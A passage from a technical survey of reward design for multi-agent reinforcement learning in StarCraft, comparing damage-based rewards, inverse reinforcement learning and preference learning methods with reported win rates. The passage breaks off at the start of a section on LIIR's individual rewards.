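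Grześ discusses a coordination game with a similar problem, which Devlin and Kudenko had used to demonstrate shaping. The first agent chooses between a safe branch with a reward of 9 and a risky one. On the risky branch, the two agents receive 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they don't. If they pick at random, the risky branch averages zero, and it is better than the safe branch only when they match more than 95% of the time. Both branches correspond to equilibria, which potential-based shaping preserves, although a well-chosen potential may steer the agents to the better one.

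QMIX has another weakness in such games. Its mixing weights can't be negative, so it can't represent that falling back is good if the partner also falls back but bad if the partner shoots.

### Experiments where the score misleads or gives no guidance

*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (Pang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared several rewards in the full game. The program was a single player with two levels of control. A controller chose between a base policy and a combat policy every eight seconds, and the chosen policy picked an action every second. The program played against the game's scripted AI at difficulty levels 1 to 10.

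One version learned from the Blizzard score. At level 2, a higher score sometimes did not come with a higher win rate. While trying to raise its score, the agent could ignore an opportunity to attack the enemy base and so miss its best chance to win. The agent was clearly pursuing the wrong goal, but this provides little evidence about damage-based rewards, because the Blizzard score measures the player's own economy and army. The experiment also did not involve a team of agents.

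In the same experiments, one version of the combat policy had a reward closer to SMAC's. It received points for the value of the enemy units and buildings it destroyed, plus a final reward for the result. Pang and colleagues report that it did only slightly worse than their best design, which rewarded the number of units and buildings. Points for destruction therefore seem to work reasonably well alongside a reward for winning.

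Pang and colleagues also tested a pure win/loss reward. It did about as well as the handcrafted reward at low difficulty levels, but relatively poorly at level 7, because agents don't win often enough against a strong opponent to learn from the wins. They therefore trained their agents against weak opponents before moving on to stronger ones, which makes wins more frequent without changing the reward.

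Two later benchmarks put teams of agents in situations where shooting at the nearest enemy is not a good strategy. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenges+* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2022) keeps SMAC's kind of reward, but the enemies no longer come to the agents in every battle. In its offensive scenarios, the team must first find the enemy, and it earns nothing until it does. In the three basic scenarios, the team is clearly stronger than the enemy, so the fight is easy once it starts.

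QMIX's results there depended heavily on luck. In three training runs on the scenario with the nearest enemies, its final win rates were 0%, 100% and 91%. On a map with more obstacles, they were 100%, 88% and 0%. Kim and colleagues explain that random actions decide whether a team ever finds the enemy during training, and that the win rate rises sharply when it does. DRIMA, an algorithm that explores better, won at least 93% in every run on all three maps with the same reward. The damage reward therefore gave no guidance in the first part of these scenarios, rather than misleading guidance, and an algorithm that explored better could succeed without it.

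*HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, includes battles in which pursuing damage should lead to defeat. Its 12 scenarios are based on the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of ruses. In one of them, 14 enemy units attack the team's main building while its seven Zealots are far away. The Zealots can't arrive in time to defend it and would probably lose a direct fight. If they approach the enemy's main building instead, the attackers break off and rush back. Because some attackers are faster than others, they arrive in small groups that the Zealots can defeat one after another.

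In another scenario, four sentries face ten zerglings and have no chance in open battle. The intended solution is to fly the sentries past the zerglings to the high ground beside the enemy's base, then block the only way up with force fields.

Nearly 80% of the combinations of 21 algorithms and 12 scenarios ended with a win rate of zero. QMIX never won in either of the two scenarios described here. A recent algorithm called dTAPE won 97% of battles in the Zealot scenario and 31% in the Sentry scenario, with large differences between runs. Hong and colleagues didn't test another reward, and their maps are also larger than SMAC's and offer more kinds of action. The failures are consistent with damage points pulling teams into hopeless fights, but hard exploration would produce them too.

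### What happens without the damage points

Damage-based rewards work well on ordinary maps. In the original SMAC tests, QMIX trained on the default damage-based reward won 97% to 100% of battles on five maps, several of which require units of different types to fight together. It won only 1% to 3% on three of the hardest maps, and Samvelyan and colleagues suspect that exploration is the bottleneck on many maps of that kind.

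In *Never Explore Repeatedly in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) removed the intermediate points, so a team received 100 at the end of a battle if it won and nothing otherwise. QMIX then performed poorly on all three maps they tested, including 3m, which has just three marines on each side. Li and colleagues conclude that successes on SMAC often depend heavily on dense rewards.

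Some algorithms did better. QPLEX, a relative of QMIX that combines the agents' values more flexibly, learned to win on 3m but not on the other two maps, while the paper's own method succeeded on all three. That method adds a bonus for exploring, which shrinks in situations the team already knows. This kind of shaping differs from a damage-based reward because it encourages novelty without specifying how to fight well. Some methods go further and train agents to reach a goal without any designed reward.

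A common compromise is annealing. The team starts with the full damage points, and the designers gradually reduce their weight $\beta$ from 1 to 0 while the win bonus stays the same:

$$R_{\text{train}} = R_{\text{win}} + \beta\,R_{\text{damage}}$$

In the earlier example, the plan that guarantees defeat but gets five kills earns $275\beta$ points, while the plan with an even chance of winning averages $100 + 165\beta$. The second plan scores higher when $\beta$ is below 0.91, so a small reduction in $\beta$ can correct the ranking.

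Annealing also has drawbacks. The value estimates have to keep up with a changing reward, and the schedule needs tuning. If the points disappear too early, the team has nothing to learn from, and if they disappear too late, it may have settled into habits that are hard to break. Annealing also doesn't help with credit assignment. Potential-based shaping with a zero potential at the end of each episode is cleaner in theory because it keeps the right objective throughout training, and Grześ points out that even the potential may change during learning under fairly mild conditions.

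### Slower learning, a lower ceiling or the wrong goal

Calling a built-in reward inefficient could mean that teams learn more slowly, stop improving too early, or learn the wrong thing. For SMAC's default reward, the evidence best supports the first meaning. Teams still reach very high win rates with it on many maps, and they do better with it than with a reward given only for winning.

On some maps, a damage-based reward may limit how well a team can eventually play. On 5m_vs_6m, both QMIX and VDN levelled off at 70%, so more training of the same kind would probably not have helped much. But that limit also depends on the algorithm, as DRIMA's results show. And on the hardest maps, a team that learns very slowly looks the same as one that can't learn at all.

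Rewarding the wrong goal is a problem with the Blizzard score and in SMAC battles where enemies regenerate. In other SMAC battles, it mainly affects teams that can't win reliably, since they may settle for dealing a lot of damage and losing.

These possibilities imply different results for a learned reward. If the damage points only slow learning, a team with a better reward should reach the same win rate in fewer steps, and the gap in win rate should close with enough training. If they limit the win rate a team can reach, the gap should remain after both learning curves have flattened. If they set the wrong goal, a team with a better reward should win more battles while collecting less of the built-in reward.

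## Learning a reward from expert demonstrations

SMAC's designers had to decide how many points to award for a kill (10) and a win (200). Inverse reinforcement learning avoids such decisions by inferring a reward that would explain recorded expert play. This requires an expert, and in most experiments with teams the expert is itself a program that researchers trained on a hand-designed reward.

### The maximum-entropy objective

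Any behaviour is optimal under many different rewards. If every action earns zero, for instance, all policies are equally good, including the expert's. The most common way around this problem is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced for single agents in 2008. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to several agents. The basic objective is

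$$\max_{r}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r] - \max_{\pi}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + \mathcal{H}(\pi)\Big)\right\}$$

The first term is the average reward the expert policy $\pi_E$ collects under a candidate reward $r$. The second is the best result any policy can achieve if it also earns a bonus for its entropy $\mathcal{H}$, a measure of how random its choices are. The search therefore favours rewards under which the expert scores high compared with the best policy for that reward.

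The expert's own policy is one of the candidates in the inner maximization, so the expression can't exceed $-\mathcal{H}(\pi_E)$. It reaches this limit only if the expert's policy maximizes the sum of reward and entropy. A reward of zero doesn't reach the limit unless the expert acts at random, because only entropy is then left to maximize.

The same objective also corresponds to a statistical model in which, apart from the game's own randomness, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. One extra point of reward therefore makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Fitting the reward means finding the one that makes the recorded games most probable. The model allows for an expert who sometimes errs, as long as mistakes that lose more reward are rarer than those that lose less.

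### The training loop

In practice, the search alternates between the reward and the policy:

1. Play some games with the current policy and record them.
2. Raise the reward for the states and actions in the expert's recordings.
3. Lower it for the states and actions in the policy's own games.
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on the new reward.
5. Repeat until the policy's games look like the expert's.

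Suppose a team has a single choice between focusing its fire and spreading it, and the expert focuses 80% of the time. Both options start with a reward of 0, so the policy picks each half the time. The expert focuses 30 percentage points more often than the policy, so with a step size of 1, the reward for focusing rises by 0.3 and the reward for spreading falls by 0.3. The best policy for these rewards, with the entropy bonus included, focuses 65% of the time. After another round, it focuses 71% of the time. The corrections shrink as the policy approaches the expert, and they stop at 80%, where the two rewards differ by 1.39.

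Step 4 takes a lot of computation in a real game, because it means solving a reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward. Adversarial methods instead alternate small updates to the reward and the policy. They train a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell the expert's actions from the policy's, and reward the policy for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

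An ordinary discriminator is a poor source of rewards. Once the policy imitates the expert perfectly, the discriminator can only guess, so it outputs 0.5 for every action. This is a weakness of MA-GAIL, the method that Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning avoids it by building the discriminator $D$ out of a learned function $f$ and the probability $q$ with which the current policy takes the action:

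$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + q}$$

The policy then trains on $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log q$, the learned reward plus a bonus for randomness. When $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, $f$ equals $\log q$ and $q$ is also the expert's probability of taking the action, so $f$ still ranks actions by how likely the expert is to take them.

A further refinement uses the potentials of Ng and colleagues to split the function $f$ into a reward $g(s,a)$ and a shaping term $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$. Such shaping doesn't change the optimal policy, so we can't tell from the recordings how much of it the expert's reward contained. Giving the shaping term a separate network keeps some of the shaping out of $g$. With one agent and under suitable assumptions, $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant.

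### Several experts at once

Song and colleagues name two obstacles to using such methods with several agents: a game may have several equilibria, and each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn. In a recording, a marine may fall back only because four teammates are covering it. Without them, falling back could be a mistake, so a reward that explains one agent's behaviour has to account for the others' behaviour.

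Yu and colleagues base MA-AIRL (multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) on a new notion of equilibrium. Agents take turns revising their actions while the others' stay fixed, and are more likely to choose actions that bring more reward. After many rounds, the distribution of their joint actions stabilizes. MA-AIRL assumes the experts play according to this distribution and fits each agent's reward to its choices given the others' choices. It uses one discriminator per agent and works without information about whether the agents are cooperating.

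In the earlier game of two marines, where both falling back earns 8 and both shooting earns 6, this model predicts that the pair will fall back together 81% of the time and shoot together 11% of the time. But real experts may have settled on shooting because they never discovered the retreat. The learned reward would then be highest for shooting together. Training a new team on a learned reward can therefore teach it to repeat the experts' failure to coordinate.

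### How many rewards fit the same recordings

Recent theory describes all the rewards that are consistent with an expert's behaviour, which researchers call the feasible set. Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for a team that shares one reward and plays the best joint policy. A reward is feasible exactly when it has the form

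$$r(s,\mathbf{a}) = -\zeta(s,\mathbf{a})\,\mathbb{1}[\pi_E(\mathbf{a}|s)=0] + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,\mathbf{a})\,V(s')$$

The last two terms are potential-based shaping with an arbitrary function $V$, where $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state. The first term is a penalty $\zeta$ for joint actions that the expert never takes. The penalty can be any non-negative number and can differ between actions.

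This freedom matters because a beginner team mostly takes actions that the expert avoids, so its learning depends on the rewards for those actions. On 5m_vs_6m, the expert uses only a few of up to 161,051 joint actions in a given situation, and its recordings don't show which of the others are nearly right and which are disastrous. In practice, a neural network estimates the missing rewards by generalizing from similar situations, and the training loop helps by lowering the reward for mistakes that the current policy makes. Whether the learned reward guides a beginner better than damage points do has to be tested.

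The ambiguity is worse when agents have separate rewards. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) illustrates this with the stag hunt. In one version, two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria.

An observer who sees only the stag equilibrium learns only that neither player would have gained by switching to hare alone. The rewards are otherwise unconstrained. The observer could assign −1 to both players for hunting hare together and 0 for choosing differently, which makes stag the best choice whatever the other player does and removes the hare equilibrium. Other values that fit equally well create equilibria in which one player hunts stag and the other hare. All these rewards are consistent with the observed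 play, but agents trained on them could behave very differently in a new setting.

Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring a reward to fit every equilibrium of the original game. That would remove much of the ambiguity, but computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general. Their main remedy is to assume that the experts choose somewhat randomly, because with enough randomness a game has only one equilibrium. How often the experts take the less common actions is also informative. In the stag hunt, we can infer from these frequencies that stag is worth 3 more than hare if the partner hunts stag and 1 less if the partner hunts hare, but we can't infer the four payoffs themselves.

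Even this information is limited. Rewards are defined for combinations of actions, but each policy covers only one agent's actions, so a player's action frequencies show only the average reward of each action over everything the partner might do. In 5m_vs_6m, with all marines alive and every enemy in range, five separate policies provide 50 independent probabilities per state, while the team reward has 161,051 values, one for each combination of actions.

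Freihaut and Ramponi show that a reward in a zero-sum game can be identified up to a constant if it is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's action. This condition fits team combat poorly because such a sum can't express that a second marine's shot at a dying enemy is wasted, which depends on both marines' actions.

They also prove an upper bound on how many samples are enough to estimate the feasible set. This bound grows with the number of joint actions, and so exponentially with the number of agents. Assumptions about the game can reduce the problem. Tian and colleagues use the fact that rotating or mirroring a situation often rotates or mirrors the right actions too, so one demonstration can stand in for several. They prove that using this symmetry never increases the worst-case bound on the reward error, but a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error in every case. Terrain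 can also break the symmetry.

### Recovering known rewards in small worlds

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL in simple two-dimensional worlds whose true rewards they knew. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to cover three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker guides a listener to the right landmark. The researchers trained experts on the true rewards, then recorded 200 episodes of 50 steps each. MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL both started from policies trained by behaviour cloning and received only these recordings.

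Yu and colleagues then compared the learned rewards with the true ones using Pearson's and Spearman's correlations. Pearson's measures how well a straight line relates the two, and Spearman's measures how well their rankings agree. A value of 1 is perfect for both.

| Task | Measure | MA-GAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Pearson | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Navigation | Spearman | 0.79 | 0.93 |
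| Communication | Pearson | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Communication | Spearman | 0.88 | 0.94 |

MA-AIRL's rewards were clearly closer to the true rewards than MA-GAIL's were. In navigation, MA-AIRL's rewards stayed highly correlated with the true ones during training, while the correlation for MA-GAIL started high and then fell sharply. This drop is expected if MA-GAIL's discriminator eventually can't distinguish the expert's behavior from the learned policy's.

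The resulting teams came close to the experts but did not surpass them. In navigation, the experts' return was −43.2, compared with −47.5 for MA-AIRL, −52.8 for MA-GAIL and −391.3 for random play (higher is better). In communication, MA-AIRL's return of −12.73 was practically equal to the experts' −12.71.

In keep-away, a third and competitive task, one agent tries to reach a target while an adversary tries to work out which target it is and block the way. The average Pearson correlation was lower, at 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MA-GAIL. But the adversary that MA-AIRL trained seems to have done better than the expert adversary, holding the expert agent to −7.37 rather than −6.80. The reported spread is about 0.3 for each figure, so this is only weak evidence of an improvement.

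These tests measure how closely a learned reward correlates with the game's built-in reward, so a reward that scored perfectly would reproduce the built-in reward's flaws. For example, a perfect copy of SMAC's default reward would still give a losing team points for five kills. Correlation is therefore a good test of the inference method, but it does not show whether a learned reward trains teams better than the built-in one.

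### Inverse Q-learning

Adversarial training can be unstable and needs many games. *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* (2020) uses an off-policy variant that needs fewer games because it reuses old ones. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) instead drops the discriminator, using a method called MAMQL.

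MAMQL learns a value for each of an agent's actions, averaged over what the other agents are likely to do. The agent picks actions with higher values more often, and training adjusts the values until its choices resemble the expert's. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so MAMQL recovers the reward by subtracting that discounted value. Because the values are averaged over the other agents' actions, this gives a reward for each agent's own action. MAMQL then fits a reward for joint actions whose averages match these individual rewards, which does not resolve the ambiguity that Freihaut and Ramponi describe.

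Haynam and colleagues used three environments. In Gems, two agents on a grid collect gems of their own colour, or purple gems that are worth six times as much but require both agents to stand on purple gems at the same moment. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In the driving task, four cars cross an intersection and have to avoid collisions. The figures are average returns under the true reward:

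| Method | Gems, per agent | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn, extended to several agents | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Behaviour cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL matched the expert's return at the intersection, and reached about 90% of it in Gems and just over half in Overcooked. It far outperformed behaviour cloning, so inferring values from the recordings was much more useful than copying the actions. MA-AIRL did no better than cloning in any of the three environments, although it did well in the particle worlds. The benefit of inverse reinforcement learning depends a lot on the method and the game.

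MAMQL derives its policies directly from action values, which it fits alongside the reward, so the table doesn't show how well a new team would learn from the recovered reward. The experts also depended on hand-designed rewards. Haynam and colleagues trained the Gems experts with added shaping that encouraged them to approach purple gems.

### Two Stalkers in SMAC

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, tested learned rewards in SMAC. In their method, BISIRL, a learner infers an expert's reward while acting alongside the expert instead of learning from finished recordings. On the map 2s_vs_1sc, two Stalkers face one spine crawler, an immobile Zerg defence structure. One Stalker was the expert, which had access to the true reward and the best cooperative policy, and the other was the learner.

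BISIRL has two nested loops. The inner loop estimates the expert's reward function from games the expert and learner have played together. The outer loop adjusts a separate reward function for the learner so that the joint policy earns more of the learner's true reward. Mao and colleagues compared BISIRL with three other reward-learning methods and with ordinary training on the built-in reward. The methods received very different information. The scores below are means and standard deviations over ten runs.

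| Method | Information available | Built-in return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | The built-in reward, for both agents | 19.01 ± 0.13 |
| CIRL (cooperative) | The assumption that both agents have the same reward | 18.94 ± 0.48 |
| MA-IRL (multi-agent) | Demonstrations based on both agents' true rewards | 18.89 ± 0.20 |
| BISIRL | Games with the expert, and the values of the learner's own true reward | 18.87 ± 0.27 |
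| ML-IRL (maximum likelihood) | Demonstrations based on the expert's true reward and the learner's initial, untrained one | 17.56 ± 0.94 |

With ten runs each, the top four scores are too close to tell apart. ML-IRL is clearly worse, probably because its demonstrations show an expert adapting to a partner with the wrong goal.

BISIRL's result is weaker evidence for learned rewards than it appears. The two Stalkers share one reward, so the learner's own reward, which BISIRL has access to, is the same function it is meant to infer from the expert. The outer loop therefore trains indirectly on the built-in reward. CIRL assumes that the agents share a reward, which is also true on this map. In a simulated crossing where a robot and a pedestrian have different goals, the robot scored −54.2 with CIRL, compared with −20.2 with ordinary training and −21.1 with BISIRL.

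The map was also easy. Ordinary training already achieved 95% of the maximum return, so a better reward could have added at most one point to the rescaled return. A spine crawler has 300 health, so a win is worth 200 of the 510 points available before rescaling. If we ignore regeneration and discounting, a return of 19.01 means the team won between 88% and 95% of its battles, and a return of 17.56 means it won between 71% and 88%.

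Mao and colleagues treat ordinary training as an upper bound that BISIRL is meant to match. In another of their games, where two agents have to hide a target from an adversary, the agents scored higher with CIRL (7.6) and ML-IRL (13.1) than with ordinary training (5.0). But scores in this game also depend on how well the adversary plays, and ML-IRL's adversary was worse than the one from ordinary training. Mao and colleagues count both of the higher scores as failures to reproduce the right behaviour.

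### Human build orders in AlphaStar

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the full game of StarCraft II, combined a built-in reward with rewards based on human games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*) first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22%, then used reinforcement learning with the full game's win/loss reward. The results show how much demonstrations can add to a sparse reward, but they provide little evidence about credit assignment within a team, because AlphaStar was a single player commanding a whole army.

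A win/loss reward barely helps an agent find new strategies. A program that plays well with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. Vinyals and colleagues therefore added pseudo-rewards. Before a training game, they drew a strategy from a human recording, described by its first 20 buildings and units and by everything the player had during the game. AlphaStar received a larger reward the closer its own game came to this description. Each pseudo-reward was active only a quarter of the time. They also penalized AlphaStar for moving away from the policy it had learned by imitation.

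The pseudo-rewards combine a hand-designed rule for measuring similarity with strategies taken from data. The method does not infer why the humans chose a build order.

In a smaller test on one map, with both sides playing Protoss, Vinyals and colleagues added one use of human data at a time. They measured strength in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 140-point lead corresponds to winning about 69% of games. They set zero at the rating of a bot that never acts.

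| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the program was weaker than the game's "very easy" bot, which was rated 418. The last step added 140 points, but it combined the pseudo-rewards with the extra input that specifies which strategy the network should follow, so the pseudo-rewards' separate contribution is unknown. The penalty made a larger difference, 380 points.

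When trained only by imitation, the full version of AlphaStar placed above 84% of ranked human players. Reinforcement learning with a win/loss reward raised that to 99.8%. AlphaStar became better than most of the players it had learned from, which closer imitation couldn't have achieved.

### Why imitation predicts a match at best

The maximum-entropy objective is fully satisfied when the expert's policy is the best response to the learned reward. Yu and colleagues note that adversarial imitation, with unlimited data and computation, reproduces exactly the expert's distribution of states and actions. Two teams with the same distribution have the same expected return under any reward, including the game's built-in one, so a perfect imitator will match the expert's return and an imperfect one will usually fall short of it.

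In the cooperative experiments, the expert was a program trained on the game's built-in reward. Rewards learned from its demonstrations at best matched the expert's performance, so they did not improve on the built-in reward.

The first of three ways past this limit is to use an expert who plays better than a team can learn to play from the built-in reward. The human players in AlphaStar's data, for example, played better than agents could learn to play from the win/loss reward alone.

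The second is to remove the expert's random mistakes. In the focused-fire example, the loop reproduces the expert's habit of spreading its fire 20% of the time. If spreading is always a mistake, a new team that maximizes the same reward without the entropy bonus will focus every time and play better than the expert. This works only for mistakes that are rarer than the right action. If the expert spreads its fire 80% of the time, the learned reward will favour spreading.

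A third reason to learn a reward from demonstrations is to make learning easier. A learned reward with the same best policy as the game's built-in reward could still give credit earlier, for example for a retreat. A new team might then need fewer training steps or avoid stalling below the expert's level.

To test for such gains, researchers would have to freeze the learned reward, train a new team on it, and train another team on the built-in reward with the same algorithm and number of steps. BISIRL comes closest, because Mao and colleagues retrained both Stalkers on the current learned rewards at every iteration, but they used a map where training on the built-in reward had left less than one point to gain.

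## Learning a reward from preferences and from the agents' own play

Researchers can fit a reward to a judge's choices between pairs of recorded battles. These choices show which play is better, which an expert demonstration alone does not, and with enough of them the reward may favour play that is better than anything in the recordings. Other methods need no judge and learn a reward from the agents' own battles, usually guided by the game's built-in reward.

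### From a choice between two battles to a reward

Most methods that learn from comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, give it in this form for teams of agents:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\sum_{\sigma_1} r(s,\mathbf{a})}}{e^{\sum_{\sigma_1} r(s,\mathbf{a})} + e^{\sum_{\sigma_2} r(s,\mathbf{a})}}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are two trajectories, and the left side is the probability that the judge prefers $\sigma_1$. Each sum is the total learned reward $r$ over the steps of one trajectory. Fitting the reward means finding the function $r$ that makes the judge's actual choices most probable.

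Suppose the judge sees two recordings of 5m_vs_6m. In battle A the marines focus their fire and win, and in battle B they spread it and lose. An untrained reward function gives A a total of 1 and B a total of 2, so the predicted probability that the judge chooses A is only 27%. The judge chooses A. With a step size of 1, training raises A's total by 0.73, the probability wrongly assigned to B, and lowers B's total by the same amount. The totals are now 1.73 and 1.27, and the predicted probability of choosing A is 61%. Another step raises it to 77%.

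If the judge always prefers A, the gap between the totals can grow without limit, so Bui and colleagues add a term that keeps the rewards from becoming too large.

The judge's choice concerns only the total rewards. It is equally consistent with A earning all its reward from one well-timed retreat or a little from each shot, so a single choice provides very little information about which actions deserve credit. Training the reward function therefore requires many comparisons, from which it can learn which actions are more common in the preferred battles.

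### Ranked recordings and rewards for teams

Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which Brown and colleagues introduced for single agents in 2019, applies this model to demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Training takes short snippets from two demonstrations and fits the reward function so that the snippet from the higher-ranked demonstration gets the higher total reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a new policy on the learned reward.

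T-REX can train agents that outperform the demonstrations they learn from. Suppose three recorded teams focus 20%, 40% and 60% of their shots, and the teams that focus more rank higher. A reward that rises with focus fits this ranking, and a new team that maximizes it may focus every shot, which no recorded team did. In Atari games and simulated robot tasks, Brown and colleagues' agents often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration.

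Extrapolation can also fail. For example, focusing every shot on one enemy is sometimes wasteful, but the recordings may contain too few cases of this for the learned reward to reflect it.

A multi-agent version of T-REX can score the joint state. The team receives one number per step, as it does from the built-in reward, so it's still hard to tell which agent earned it. The Multi-Agent Preference Transformer (MAPT), which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a cascade of transformers, networks that learn how much each part of their input matters for the others. The cascade models dependencies over time and between teammates. In principle, the reward for a marine's retreat can then reflect that the marine was hit a few steps earlier and that a teammate is covering it. Liu and colleagues compared Learning before Interaction with MAPT and a multi-agent T-REX.

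### When the labels come from the built-in reward

Bui and colleagues note that no human-labelled preference datasets exist for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Researchers therefore often use a script to label preferences, commonly one that picks the trajectory with the higher built-in return. Brown and colleagues also ranked most of their demonstrations by the game's true score.

A reward fitted to such labels reconstructs the built-in reward, including its flaws. With enough comparisons, it will rank trajectories in the same order. According to the result Abboud and Gal restate, the two rewards then have the same optimal policies in an environment without randomness.

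The reconstructed reward could still be easier to learn from, but it isn't evidence that a team could do without the designers' rule, because every label came from that rule.

Bui and colleagues use a less direct rule, drawing pairs of trajectories from datasets of different quality, such as "poor", "medium" and "good", and labelling the one from the better dataset as preferred. They don't need to look up either trajectory's return, but the labels still depend to some extent on the built-in reward, because such datasets normally come from programs that trained on it.

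They also created labels with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The prompt described the states in two trajectories, including health, shields, positions and weapon cooldowns, and the model chose the better trajectory. These labels are more independent of the built-in reward, although a model given mostly health figures may well reward damage too.

### O-MAPL: fitting values instead of a reward

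Most earlier methods for teams first fit a reward to the comparisons and then train a policy on it. Bui and colleagues argue that this requires many comparisons to cover the possible situations, and that a mismatch between the two stages can make the policy worse. Their method, Offline Multi-Agent Preference Learning (O-MAPL), learns the values of joint actions directly from a fixed set of recordings. Like MAMQL, it uses the link between rewards and values:

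$$r(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

O-MAPL substitutes the right-hand side for $r$ in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training then adjusts $Q$ until this expression has a higher total over the preferred trajectories. O-MAPL alternates between updating $Q$ and updating $V(s)$, which is a kind of soft maximum of $Q$ over the joint actions in the recordings. Researchers could compute a reward from $Q$ and $V$, but O-MAPL doesn't need one.

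A mixing network adds up the agents' individual value estimates with non-negative weights. Bui and colleagues prove that this sum makes the preference objective concave in the agents' values and in the mixing weights, which makes training more stable. The objective loses this concavity if the mixing network has two layers.

To get a policy for each agent, O-MAPL uses a selective form of behaviour cloning. Each agent learns to predict its recorded actions, but each recorded step counts with the weight

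$$e^{(Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - V(s))/\beta}$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how selective the copying is. A step whose joint action has a value $\beta$ above $V(s)$ counts 2.7 times as much as one whose value equals $V(s)$, and a step with a value $\beta$ below counts 0.37 times as much. All agents use the same weight for a step, so a marine that wasted its shot in an otherwise excellent joint action still learns to copy that shot. Only other recordings of similar situations can correct this.

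Bui and colleagues tested O-MAPL on four SMAC maps and 15 SMACv2 tasks, with 2,000 pairs of trajectories per task. The table compares it with cloning the preferred trajectories and with the two-stage approach. Each cell gives the win rate in percent, first with rule-based labels and then with GPT-4o's labels. The last row averages the 15 SMACv2 tasks.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | Separate reward, then training | O-MAPL |
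|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 59.6 / 65.6 | 63.5 / 65.2 | 74.4 / 79.5 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 16.8 / 18.2 | 16.0 / 17.4 | 19.3 / 20.7 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0.6 / 0.8 | 1.6 / 3.7 | 4.5 / 6.1 |
| corridor | 89.3 / 89.6 | 49.0 / 57.6 | 93.2 / 94.5 |
| SMACv2 average | 21.6 / 26.3 | 22.3 / 27.8 | 31.7 / 35.3 |

O-MAPL beat behaviour cloning by about ten percentage points on SMACv2, so the comparisons contained useful information beyond which trajectories to copy. Much of this gain doesn't depend on the learned mixing weights, since a simpler variant that adds the agents' values with equal weights averaged 28.8% and 32.3%. Most of the individual figures have a spread of about 20 points, which makes small differences on one map meaningless. But O-MAPL had the highest or joint highest win rate on 17 of the 19 tasks with rule-based labels and on 18 with GPT-4o's labels.

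The method with a separate reward was barely better than cloning on SMACv2 and far worse on corridor. This is a poor result for explicit learned rewards, but the reward may not be the cause, because the method also used a different algorithm, OMIGA, to turn the reward into a policy.

O-MAPL had higher win rates with GPT-4o's labels than with rule-based labels on 18 of the 19 tasks. Cloning also improved, by almost five points on SMACv2, which suggests that GPT-4o was better at identifying good battles. The rule always ranks a trajectory from the better dataset higher, even if that battle went badly, whereas GPT-4o's labels were based on the battles themselves.

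None of the teams in this comparison trained on SMAC's built-in reward, so the results don't show whether a reward learned from preferences is better. O-MAPL's win rate of about 20% on 5m_vs_6m is far below the 70% that QMIX reached in the original SMAC tests, but QMIX trained by playing the game, while O-MAPL had only recordings to learn from.

### LIIR: a reward for each agent

Du, Han and colleagues (2019), in *LIIR*, replace the judge with the team's own results. Their method gives every agent an individual reward in addition to the shared one, so that the agents no longer all receive the same number. Agent $i$ trains on

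$$r_{i,t} = r^{\text{team}}_t + \lambda\, r^{\text{ind}}_{i,t}(\eta)$$

The first term is the game's built-in reward. The second comes from a network with parameters $\eta$ and is weighted by $\lambda$, which was 0.01 in LIIR's experiments.

LIIR has to choose $\eta$ so that agents who pursue their individual returns also earn more for the team. This is a two-level optimization problem:

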